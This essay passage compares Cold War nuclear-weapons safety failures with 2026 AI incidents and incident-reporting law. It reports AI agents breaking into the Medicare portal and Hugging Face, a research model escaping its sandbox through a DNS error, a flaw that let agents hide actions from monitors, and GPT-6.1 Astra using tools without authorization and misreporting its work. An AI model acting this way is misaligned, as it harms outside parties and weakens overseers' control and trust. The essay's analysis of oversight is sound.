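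An earlier episode suggests that the officials may have been protecting themselves from criticism of how they managed the stockpile. In 1974 Sandia told the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission that seven air-delivered weapons systems needed retirement or modification. Its staff brought a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Defense officials reacted angrily and saw the briefing as a challenge to their management. Stevens was involved in these disputes and gives one side of them. If he is right, though, secrecy alone cannot explain the failure to learn, because these officials had been shown the evidence.

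### What the designers did not see

The clearest case of structural secrecy involves a 225-page document that Eric Schlosser obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. It lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, or roughly two a week. The Pentagon's public list contains 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser says he showed the document to Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, the two leading safety engineers at Sandia during the Cold War. They had never seen it or heard of many of the events in it, and reading about them greatly upset both men.

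The document was marked "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is the legal category for information about nuclear weapon design, which Sandia's engineers worked with every day, so classification alone does not explain why the list never reached them. Schlosser does not give a reason. A plausible explanation is that the military compiled the list for its own purposes and no routine existed for passing it to the laboratory. In that case, nobody would have had to decide to withhold it from Peurifoy and Stevens.

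Sandia did learn about the big accidents, because its staff helped to investigate them, but it knew much less about the routine mishaps that might have warned of the next one. In December 1964, the part of a Minuteman missile that held the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of its silo in South Dakota. According to Sandia's report on the accident, the clean-up could have led to a serious mishap if technicians had not isolated the warhead from static and other electricity. The table of contents of Stevens's history also lists chapters on Goldsboro, Thule and several other crashes.

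Turnover made the gap worse. Stevens observes that military postings and Pentagon appointments tended to be short, while people at Sandia often spent a whole career on the weapons. He rightly counts this continuity as a strength of the civilian laboratories. But Sandia's long-serving staff did not see the daily incidents, and the people who did soon moved to other jobs.

The two totals cover different periods, and Schlosser says that some entries on the longer list are trivial while others are serious. The gap between 32 and 1,000 therefore doesn't measure how much the Pentagon hid. It does show how much of the services' accident record had never been read by two of the people best able to interpret it.

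### What counts as a Broken Arrow

The 32 accidents on the public list are those the Pentagon classes as "Broken Arrows". Schlosser gives the official definition of a Broken Arrow as an accident with a US weapon that causes an unauthorized launch or jettisoning, a fire, an explosion, a release of radioactivity or a full-scale detonation. Damage to a weapon that does not threaten the public is a "Bent Spear", and the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon is an "Empty Quiver".

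This definition sorts events by what visibly happened, not by how close a weapon came to exploding. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation, in some cases because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material. He gives the Pentagon some credit for listing them anyway. But a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile carrying a warhead would technically not have been a Broken Arrow, although a detonation would have been more likely than in those 16 accidents.

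Some of these uncounted events were dangerous. In the spring of 1960, a crew unloaded a Mark 7 atomic bomb from a Navy plane with its X-Unit charged. The X-Unit sent electricity to the bomb's detonators, so the bomb was ready to explode. Schlosser says a fall of six or seven feet could have been enough to set off some older bombs in that state. Nothing burned, leaked or blew up, so the event did not fit the definition. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, told Schlosser that in the same year he watched handlers at a NATO base pull out a Mark 7's arming wires as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. Crews rarely wrote such mistakes down, so even the list of 1,000 is probably incomplete.

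A fire at the Lakenheath air base in England is missing from the public list for a different reason. In January 1961, the pilot of an F-100D fighter on alert started his engines, and the plane's underwing fuel tanks dropped off by mistake and ruptured on the runway. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosives could detonate.

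The official definition includes fires, so the Lakenheath accident should have been on the list. According to Schlosser, the United States and Britain both denied that it had happened, because it occurred at an overseas base. The list therefore has gaps for two reasons: the definition did not cover the charged Mark 7, and the two governments denied the Lakenheath accident. A better definition would have fixed only the first.

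### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on November 23. With the later parliamentary hearing, the sequence runs as follows:

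- June 19, Australian time: The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- August 12: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
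- September 11: Staff at the agency found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: The agency confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
- September 19: The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
- October 6: OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

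The harm was small, but how the news travelled is more worrying. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

For up to 54 days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed what the agent had done. The company had records of it but reviewed them only after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. This looks like a new form of structural secrecy. At SAC, the people who needed the information were in a different organization from the one that had it, whereas OpenAI had the information itself, in logs too large for anyone to read without a reason to look.

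Another 29 days passed between the entry of August 12 and the email. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the Sydney hearing, Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He called the company's response "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the formal notice, so the company had a chance to raise the matter sooner. None of this proves that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, since outsiders cannot easily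 tell whether a company is checking its facts or putting off bad news.

The information then failed to spread within the Australian government. Services Australia's security staff treated the email as a report of an ordinary software flaw and concentrated on confirming and containing it. The AI Safety Institute, which studies how AI systems behave, heard nothing until a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. The aide suggested advising the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody seems to have meant to exclude the institute. The agency had a procedure for handling vulnerabilities, but it didn't cover what to do about an AI agent that had found one.

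Some officials were also worried about publicity. On September 18, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". He may have had a good reason, because his staff were still checking the logs. But a ministerial briefing that day flagged the incident as sensitive because of heavy media coverage of AI. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later that month and criticized OpenAI for taking too long.

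The government ordered a rapid review and published the review's 18 recommendations on November 10. The government did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog that cites the *Guardian* on this point. Other agencies and developers can therefore read the reviewers' recommendations but not their findings about what went wrong. Documents that parliament received two weeks later, at a senator's request, fill part of that gap.

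### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act do require reports from frontier developers.

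| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
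| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

The deadlines matter less than the definitions. California requires a report of a "critical safety incident", and its law lists four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
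2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

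Only the item on deception covers a near miss. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the first item would not require the developer to report it until someone got hurt. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and nothing published so far suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI about it. The breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident, just as the charged Mark 7 did not count as a Broken Arrow.

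The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader rule. It covered theft of weights, failures of important controls and a model acting without a user's request, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would therefore have covered many near misses. Later amendments largely replaced this rule with California's approach but kept the bill's shorter deadline.

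The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. This rule comes closer to covering an event like the Medicare breach, but Services Australia rated that breach as low in impact, so a company could reasonably argue that it was not serious.

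One other California provision could bring out earlier warnings. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The Medicare agent was in internal use when it broke in. But a company has far more room to choose what to include in a summary of a risk assessment than in a report of a particular event.

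Australia may go further. Its third recommendation refers to reporting "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", with no requirement that anyone was harmed. "Misaligned" here describes a system doing things its developer or user did not intend. A rule in those words would cover the Medicare breach and many near misses.

Mandatory reporting in Australia is still only a proposal. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government says it will make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation is for officials to "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. The government expects to publish national standards by the end of 2026 and to bring an AI bill to parliament in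 2027.

The same package could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Officials are considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A company that searched its logs thoroughly would then be collecting evidence against itself. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, similar to no-fault reporting schemes in other industries. The strength of that protection will probably affect what companies report more than the length of the deadline.

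### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy serves safety. Stevens was hampered by not seeing accident reports, but he also argued for restricting design information. While helping to write a Sandia report on nuclear safety in 1961, he noticed that the manuals for military personnel explained the weapons in great detail. He feared that they could show someone with bad intentions how to set off a bomb without authorization. He recommended giving the manuals to fewer people and cutting details that readers did not need.

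AI developers face the same problem. If a company publishes a flaw before anyone has fixed it, attackers can use it. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's refusals can serve as instructions. Model weights need even stronger protection, because whoever copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

The difficulty is greatest when a flaw affects several companies. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that works on one developer's model or monitor may work on another's. The other developers would then gain most from hearing about it, but a public report would expose them until they had fixed the flaw. This is the best argument for sharing such findings privately first, but it does not justify keeping them from the other developers.

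Much of what an organization needs to learn from an accident is no use to an attacker. A company could publish the following without weakening anyone's security:

- when the event happened, when staff discovered it and how;
- what task the agent had and what access it had;
- which type of safeguard should have stopped it;
- whether similar events had happened before;
- what the company changed afterwards.

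A developer can give the technical details to the affected party immediately and to everyone else after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI partly did this when it emailed Services Australia that a model could run commands on the server through the public interface without a password, and offered supporting evidence. The agency took the portal offline before the public heard anything. If the email had arrived in August and gone to someone who would read it that day, it would have been a fairly good example of how to disclose a flaw.

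The nuclear services could have made the same distinction. They could have told the British public about the fire at Lakenheath without revealing the design of the Mark 28. Giving the list of 1,000 incidents to Peurifoy and Stevens would have carried almost no security risk, because both men already knew how the weapons worked.

### Disclosure without much shared learning

Judging by the Medicare case, AI companies disclose more than the nuclear services did, and much sooner. OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach, whereas Sandia's two leading safety engineers saw the 1967 list of 1,000 incidents only when a journalist showed it to them decades later. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. It could probably have kept the Medicare breach quiet, since Information Age reports that Kwon agreed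 it might never have come to light without the company's email. The US and British governments, by contrast, denied the fire at Lakenheath.

This comparison favours the companies in one respect, because the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins both affected outsiders, who had a claim to know. The Air Force also acknowledged accidents that outsiders could see, such as the crash at Goldsboro. A failure that stays inside the company, such as an agent disabling a monitor on an internal system without doing damage, is a harder test of openness. Outsiders have almost no way to tell how often such failures happen or what share of them a developer reports.

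There is good evidence of learning within OpenAI. After one accident, it searched its records, found others, and warned the organizations affected. The company was using around 7,000 dedicated processors to help it review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. SAC never had a comparable way to search its own past, because so many crews did not record their mistakes. Logs give AI developers an advantage if they keep them and read them before an accident forces them to.

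There is much less evidence that companies learn from each other. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that his company had not found similar cases involving Australian government websites, which suggests that it had looked. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They do so confidentially, so outsiders cannot judge how much they share. Neither the tabled documents nor the reported testimony shows another developer changing a procedure because of what happened at OpenAI.

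Of the nuclear findings on secrecy, the one about structural secrecy applies best to AI developers, because structural secrecy can arise in any large organization with divided responsibilities. The Medicare case shows it in both a company and a government. The finding about deliberate classification applies less well, because a developer can describe an accident without revealing the details an attacker would want. How far companies hide failures to protect their reputations is unknown.

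California's law will not settle that question soon. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Because the law's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses, the summary could be almost empty even in a year with many close calls. Treating it as a count of everything that went wrong would repeat the mistake of treating the list of 32 Broken Arrows as complete.

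## Readiness against safety: when an organization's goals conflict

Learning about a danger is of little use if the organization will not give up anything to reduce it. According to *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, The Nation's review of Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, it is easy to design a nuclear weapon that always works when ordered, or one that never goes off by accident. Doing both is extraordinarily difficult, because any safety feature makes the weapon at least slightly more likely to fail when needed. This always/never dilemma is a goal conflict, a situation in which an organization must give up some of one aim to get more of another.

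The military had seen safety devices fail. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory put a safety device in the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, and the Navy later found that the warhead could not fire. Livermore spent four years trying to fix it before the Navy had to replace every warhead. Early versions of the lock that prevents unauthorized use had batteries that ran down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore had some basis for opposing locks on the grounds that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness".

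A few measures avoided the conflict. Better firefighting at bomber bases, for example, made accidents less dangerous without slowing take-offs, but it cost money that SAC preferred to spend on bombers.

### Why good intentions do not settle it

Readiness is easier to measure than safety. A commander can count the bombers that are ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and an inspector can time them, but nobody can count the accidents that a safer bomb prevented.

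Suppose a group of old bombs has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and a refit would cut that to 1 in 1,000. An officer who serves for three years has a 97% chance (0.99³) of seeing no catastrophe if he refuses the refit, and a 99.7% chance if he pays for it. His safety record will almost certainly look the same either way, but the refit takes weapons off alert and costs money. Over thirty years, the refit cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 26% to 3%. No officer holds a post for that long, so even one who cares about safety gets little credit for paying for it.

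The way the government paid for weapons made this worse. A civilian agency funded them, but the military decided which ones it wanted. Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer, called the military "a customer who had no budget responsibility". The laboratories competed for its orders and, according to Schlosser, were reluctant to criticize it.

According to Peurifoy's notes, the Air Force would accept a new safety device only if it required no changes to aircraft already in service, no extra steps for the crew and no Air Force money. Devices in newly designed weapons could often meet these conditions, and from 1976 Sandia got them into new bombs with fairly little resistance. Refitting old weapons was much harder. The strength of the conflict therefore depended on who had to give something up, as well as on how much safety the device added.

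### Keeping bombers in the air

SAC began its airborne alert when it feared a surprise attack and the United States had few long-range missiles. An enemy could destroy bombers on the ground, but not those already in flight. But this meant crews flew thousands of hours with hydrogen bombs on board, including while refuelling in mid-air.

The flights continued after the crash at Goldsboro in January 1961. That March, another B-52 on alert ran out of fuel and crashed near Yuba City, California, with two nuclear weapons on board. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in southern Spain, and seven crew members died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land and one into the sea. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs that hit land partly detonated and scattered plutonium over a village.

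By 1966 missiles and warning radars had made the flights less necessary, so Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, proposed cutting them. SAC and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. The government stopped the flights only after one of those bombers crashed near Thule in January 1968.

The flights were easier to justify in 1961, when a surprise attack seemed a serious possibility and bombers that could survive one might have deterred it. Each new missile reduced what the flights added to deterrence, but a bomber full of fuel and hydrogen bombs remained as dangerous as before. SAC defended the flights in 1966, even though the trade-off between deterrence and safety had become much worse since 1961.

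The Pentagon counts 31 Broken Arrows between 1950 and 1968 and only one since. The end of the airborne alert probably explains much of that drop, although calmer relations with the Soviet Union and safer weapons may also have helped.

At Malmstrom in October 1962, officers at the base chose readiness over safety themselves. The Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service during the Cuban missile crisis. The system was designed to require crews in two separate control centres to agree to a launch, so that no single crew could start a war. The officers removed this safeguard so that they could launch immediately and on their own. With war apparently days away, the benefit was obvious to everyone at the base, while the harm would appear only if someone misused the new arrangement. No general had to order the officers to put readiness first, because readiness was their unit's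 whole purpose.

### Sixteen years to deal with old bombs

By 1972 Sandia had developed the main devices needed to keep a bomb safe in a fire or a crash. Peurifoy became its director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports available to him and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, asked the government to refit or retire the older weapons. They met one refusal or delay after another:

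- **February 1974:** Some of Sandia's own managers objected that a refit would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research.
- **April 1974:** Major General Ernest Graves, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, listened to a briefing and did nothing.
- **Late 1974:** Fowler put the request in writing. The Defense Department replied that the size of the problem was "not readily apparent", and the government commissioned studies.
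- **1979:** The Pentagon agreed to schedule some refits, provided that the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons.
- **1984 and 1985:** Work began on the Mark 28, the bomb at the top of Sandia's list of concerns, and stopped a year later when the money ran out.
- **Late 1980s:** The Air Force argued that it had improved its fire precautions and would soon retire the few old weapons that remained.

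The studies alone took years. Stevens's history has separate headings for a joint safety study in 1975 and 1976, a study by the Joint Chiefs from 1975 to 1977, and a new initiative by Sandia in the autumn of 1977. By mid-1985, Sandia's engineers had also given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, 800 of them from outside Sandia.

In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of Livermore later told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. In 1988 SAC still had about a thousand W69 warheads on its alert bombers. The December 1990 ban came sixteen years after Fowler's letter and twenty-two years after the Pentagon had set stricter safety standards for new weapons.

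The refits were expensive but affordable, and officials preferred to spend the money on other things. The White House budget office estimated that refitting the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million. In 1979 the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion to equip its B-52s with cruise missiles.

The delay can reasonably be defended, because replacing old weapons with safer new ones avoids paying twice, and by the late 1980s replacement had removed most of the types on the 1974 list. But Sandia's managers had argued in 1974 that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. More than a decade later, some of the old weapons had been on alert the whole time, and the Air Force was still giving the coming retirement of old weapons as a reason not to act.

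### What readiness means for an AI company

A frontier AI developer needs to get its best model on sale before customers go elsewhere. Release dates and revenue are the obvious equivalents of SAC's readiness, and both are easy to measure, as was the number of bombers on a runway.

Research speed is a less visible equivalent of readiness. Developers use their own models to build the next ones, so restricting a model internally slows the whole company. OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The larger GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

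Some of the work lost to safety measures can be estimated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that check what models do during training and tests, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity they check. If a company had no spare computing power and monitored everything this way, it would get about a sixth less work done (1/1.2 is 0.83). OpenAI's real loss is probably smaller, because it requires this monitoring for only some of its work and the overhead varies a lot.

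Stopping research can also reduce safety. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and a model that is switched off can't do that. When the company moved paused work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety research first, which was a sensible way to reduce the conflict but does not remove it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke that month of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance". He also spoke of preparing for the same kind of development elsewhere.

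### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

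The company made the decision itself, without an accident forcing it. It argued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026), that if one company stops while its rivals race ahead, the world ends up less safe. That may be true, but a pledge to pause is most useful when a company seems to have the most to lose by pausing, because people make the pledge before they are under pressure. A condition about competitors returns the decision about whether to pause to executives who have a release deadline to meet and a reason to believe that a rival is close behind.

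Anthropic lost nothing immediately by making the change and avoided a possible future loss. The company denies that its commitment to safety has weakened. In August it argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Twelve days after that report, Anthropic said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge, but outsiders no longer had a public rule they could use to say when it must pause.

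### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI made four decisions in two months that put safety ahead of speed:

| Decision | What triggered it | How long it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in in July, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | "Great cost and delays" to research, in OpenAI's words |
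| Delay to Astra | The same signs, announced on August 7 | Until early September | Hard to judge, because OpenAI had announced no launch date |
| Pause in training its most capable models | A model reached the internet on September 20 | 11 days, until October 1 | Lost training time, and a large amount of computing power for security tests |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Permanent for that version | A launch planned for October |

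The company decided all of this itself. A White House official said it voluntarily told the US government about the delay to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says an internal safety group may review such decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The executives who want the next model therefore have a large say in when a pause ends.

The August pause was partial and applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. But OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research systems. It reviewed that work item by item before allowing it to resume, and a significant amount had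 still not resumed by mid-August.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted once new security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, a research model escaped from an environment that should have had no internet access. It exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The escape shows that OpenAI could not rely on its own judgment that its systems were secure enough. It does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early to save time, since careful engineers also miss configuration errors.

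During the September pause, OpenAI assigned teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside, including those for logging and authentication. Some of the flaws let agents escape from isolated machines and reach the live internet. OpenAI said that none of the routes was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause clearly improved safety somewhat, since the company probably would not have found so much so quickly with training still running and staff focused on the next model.

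OpenAI has since made this kind of testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reports. The company has also reserved substantial computing power for the testing. A permanent budget is harder to cut quietly than a temporary effort after an accident, and Sandia's engineers never had a permanent budget for their refits.

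Outsiders could not check the restart as it happened, because OpenAI did not announce until October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, two independent safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

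### An agent that finishes the job

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest parallel to the always/never dilemma. Users want an agent that always finishes its task and never does anything they have not authorized. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Astra completed difficult tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within its limits. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when that could be unsafe.

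The two results may be connected. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is done. A model that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more. OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reports both remarks in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* and notes that OpenAI decided to shelve the release shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

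This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses. The August pause followed an accident outside the company, and a breakout forced the September one. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the GPT-6.1 results if the company had kept quiet and released the model. But OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny at the time, and another incident with a new product would have been very damaging.

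The delay lasted only weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and planned further training to correct the behaviour. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which InfoCity reports beat the original Astra on a test of long tasks at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI says in its November post that its safety requirements slow its releases, which is probably true, but it did not lose its place in the market.

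### Do customers pay for safety?

A company might reply that it faces no such conflict, because customers want models they can trust. OpenAI does sell safety as a feature. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it calls the model its "most aligned" and tells customers they can delegate work to it with greater confidence. In a test with very hard or impossible tasks, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

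The argument works for harms that customers suffer themselves and can trace to the model. If an agent deletes a company's files or lies about having finished a report, the company may switch to a competitor. Both faults in GPT-6.1 were largely of this kind. So when OpenAI most clearly chose safety over a release date, its safety and sales goals overlapped considerably.

Customers are a much weaker check on safety when someone else suffers the harm. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia's Medicare agency had asked an OpenAI agent to do anything on its systems. A customer whose agent gets an answer by breaking into a stranger's server may be pleased with the answer and never hear about the break-in. Customers also provide no check on accidents during training, because they have not yet seen the model.

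Safety directly conflicts with the interests of customers who want to misuse a model, such as a criminal seeking help with a cyberattack. Safety measures can also burden honest customers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for the previous model. But OpenAI warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense. Each false alarm gives a paying customer a reason to complain, and no one sees the attacks that the checks prevent.

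Rare catastrophes are the hardest case, because if a model causes a disaster once in ten million tasks, almost every customer will find it perfectly reliable. Buyers cannot favor a company whose risk is one in ten million over a company whose risk is one in a million unless someone measures and publishes the difference.

SAC also had its own strong reasons to want safe weapons, since an accidental explosion at a bomber base would have killed its crews first and destroyed its aircraft. It still resisted the refits for years, which shows that an organization with strong reasons to avoid a disaster can still put off paying to prevent it.

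### How much of the conflict carries over

The mechanism Sagan's research points to is present in AI companies. They can measure speed and sales more easily than the absence of a catastrophe, and their safeguards use computing power and time that could go to the next model. The record of 2026 is still better than SAC's, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work within weeks of an accident, whereas SAC continued its airborne alert for seven years after Goldsboro.

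Part of the difference is that a company can tolerate a short interruption. Political leaders required the nuclear forces to be ready 365 days a year, according to the passage from Sagan that Milan quotes. SAC could have seen two weeks without bombers on alert as an invitation to attack, whereas a company that stops training for two weeks delays its next model by about two weeks. AI companies can also test their systems for some dangerous behaviour before release, which gives safety staff a number to weigh against a launch date. Peurifoy had burned circuit boards as evidence, but he had no figure for how likely an accident was to set off a particular bomb.

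The difference may disappear when safety requires a larger sacrifice. The Air Force accepted safer designs in new weapons but resisted changes to weapons it already relied on. OpenAI's decisions in August and September all concerned models that were in training or not yet available to customers, and none involved withdrawing a model that was already earning money. A closer equivalent of the delayed refits would be a company that finds a serious but unproven danger in its best-selling model when a safer replacement is still a year away.

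## Blaming the operator

Leaders who have put off paying for safety have a particular reason to prefer an explanation in which one person made a mistake. The politics of blame that Sagan described works in four steps:

1. Investigators find that the last person who acted broke a rule, and stop there.
2. Nobody examines the design of the equipment, the schedule or the budget.
3. Colleagues hide their own mistakes.
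4. Leaders receive fewer reports and conclude that safety has improved.

Suppose the crews at a base make 100 mistakes a month and report 80 of them. After the base punishes someone, the crews report only 20. Reported mistakes have fallen by 75%, although the crews still make 100 a month. If the true number then rose to 150 and crews still reported a fifth of them, leaders would see 30 reports and still think the base was safer than before the punishment.

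Blaming the operator is hard to resist because the operator usually did make a mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the car industry promoted the view that crashes were isolated cases of reckless driving, until Ralph Nader drew attention in 1965 to the design of the cars. The paper advises investigators to assume that the people running a system generally act in good faith, on the information they have. Investigators who start from this assumption have to ask why the action made sense at the time.

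The deadliest accident with a Titan II, the largest missile in the US arsenal, shows how much investigators can miss by stopping early. In August 1965, a fire in a silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 civilian workers who were strengthening the silo against nuclear attack. Air Force investigators concluded that a welder had struck a hydraulic line. But the welder did not decide to leave the missile in the silo, full of fuel, while the men worked around it.

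### The dropped socket at Damascus

Fifteen years later, at about 6:30 p.m. on September 18, 1980, a young airman, David Powell, was servicing a Titan II near Damascus, Arkansas, when the socket came off his ratchet. It fell past the work platform and pierced the missile's lower fuel tank. Accounts give its weight as eight or nine pounds and the fall as 70 or 80 feet. A recent rule required a torque wrench instead of a ratchet, but the team had left theirs in the truck.

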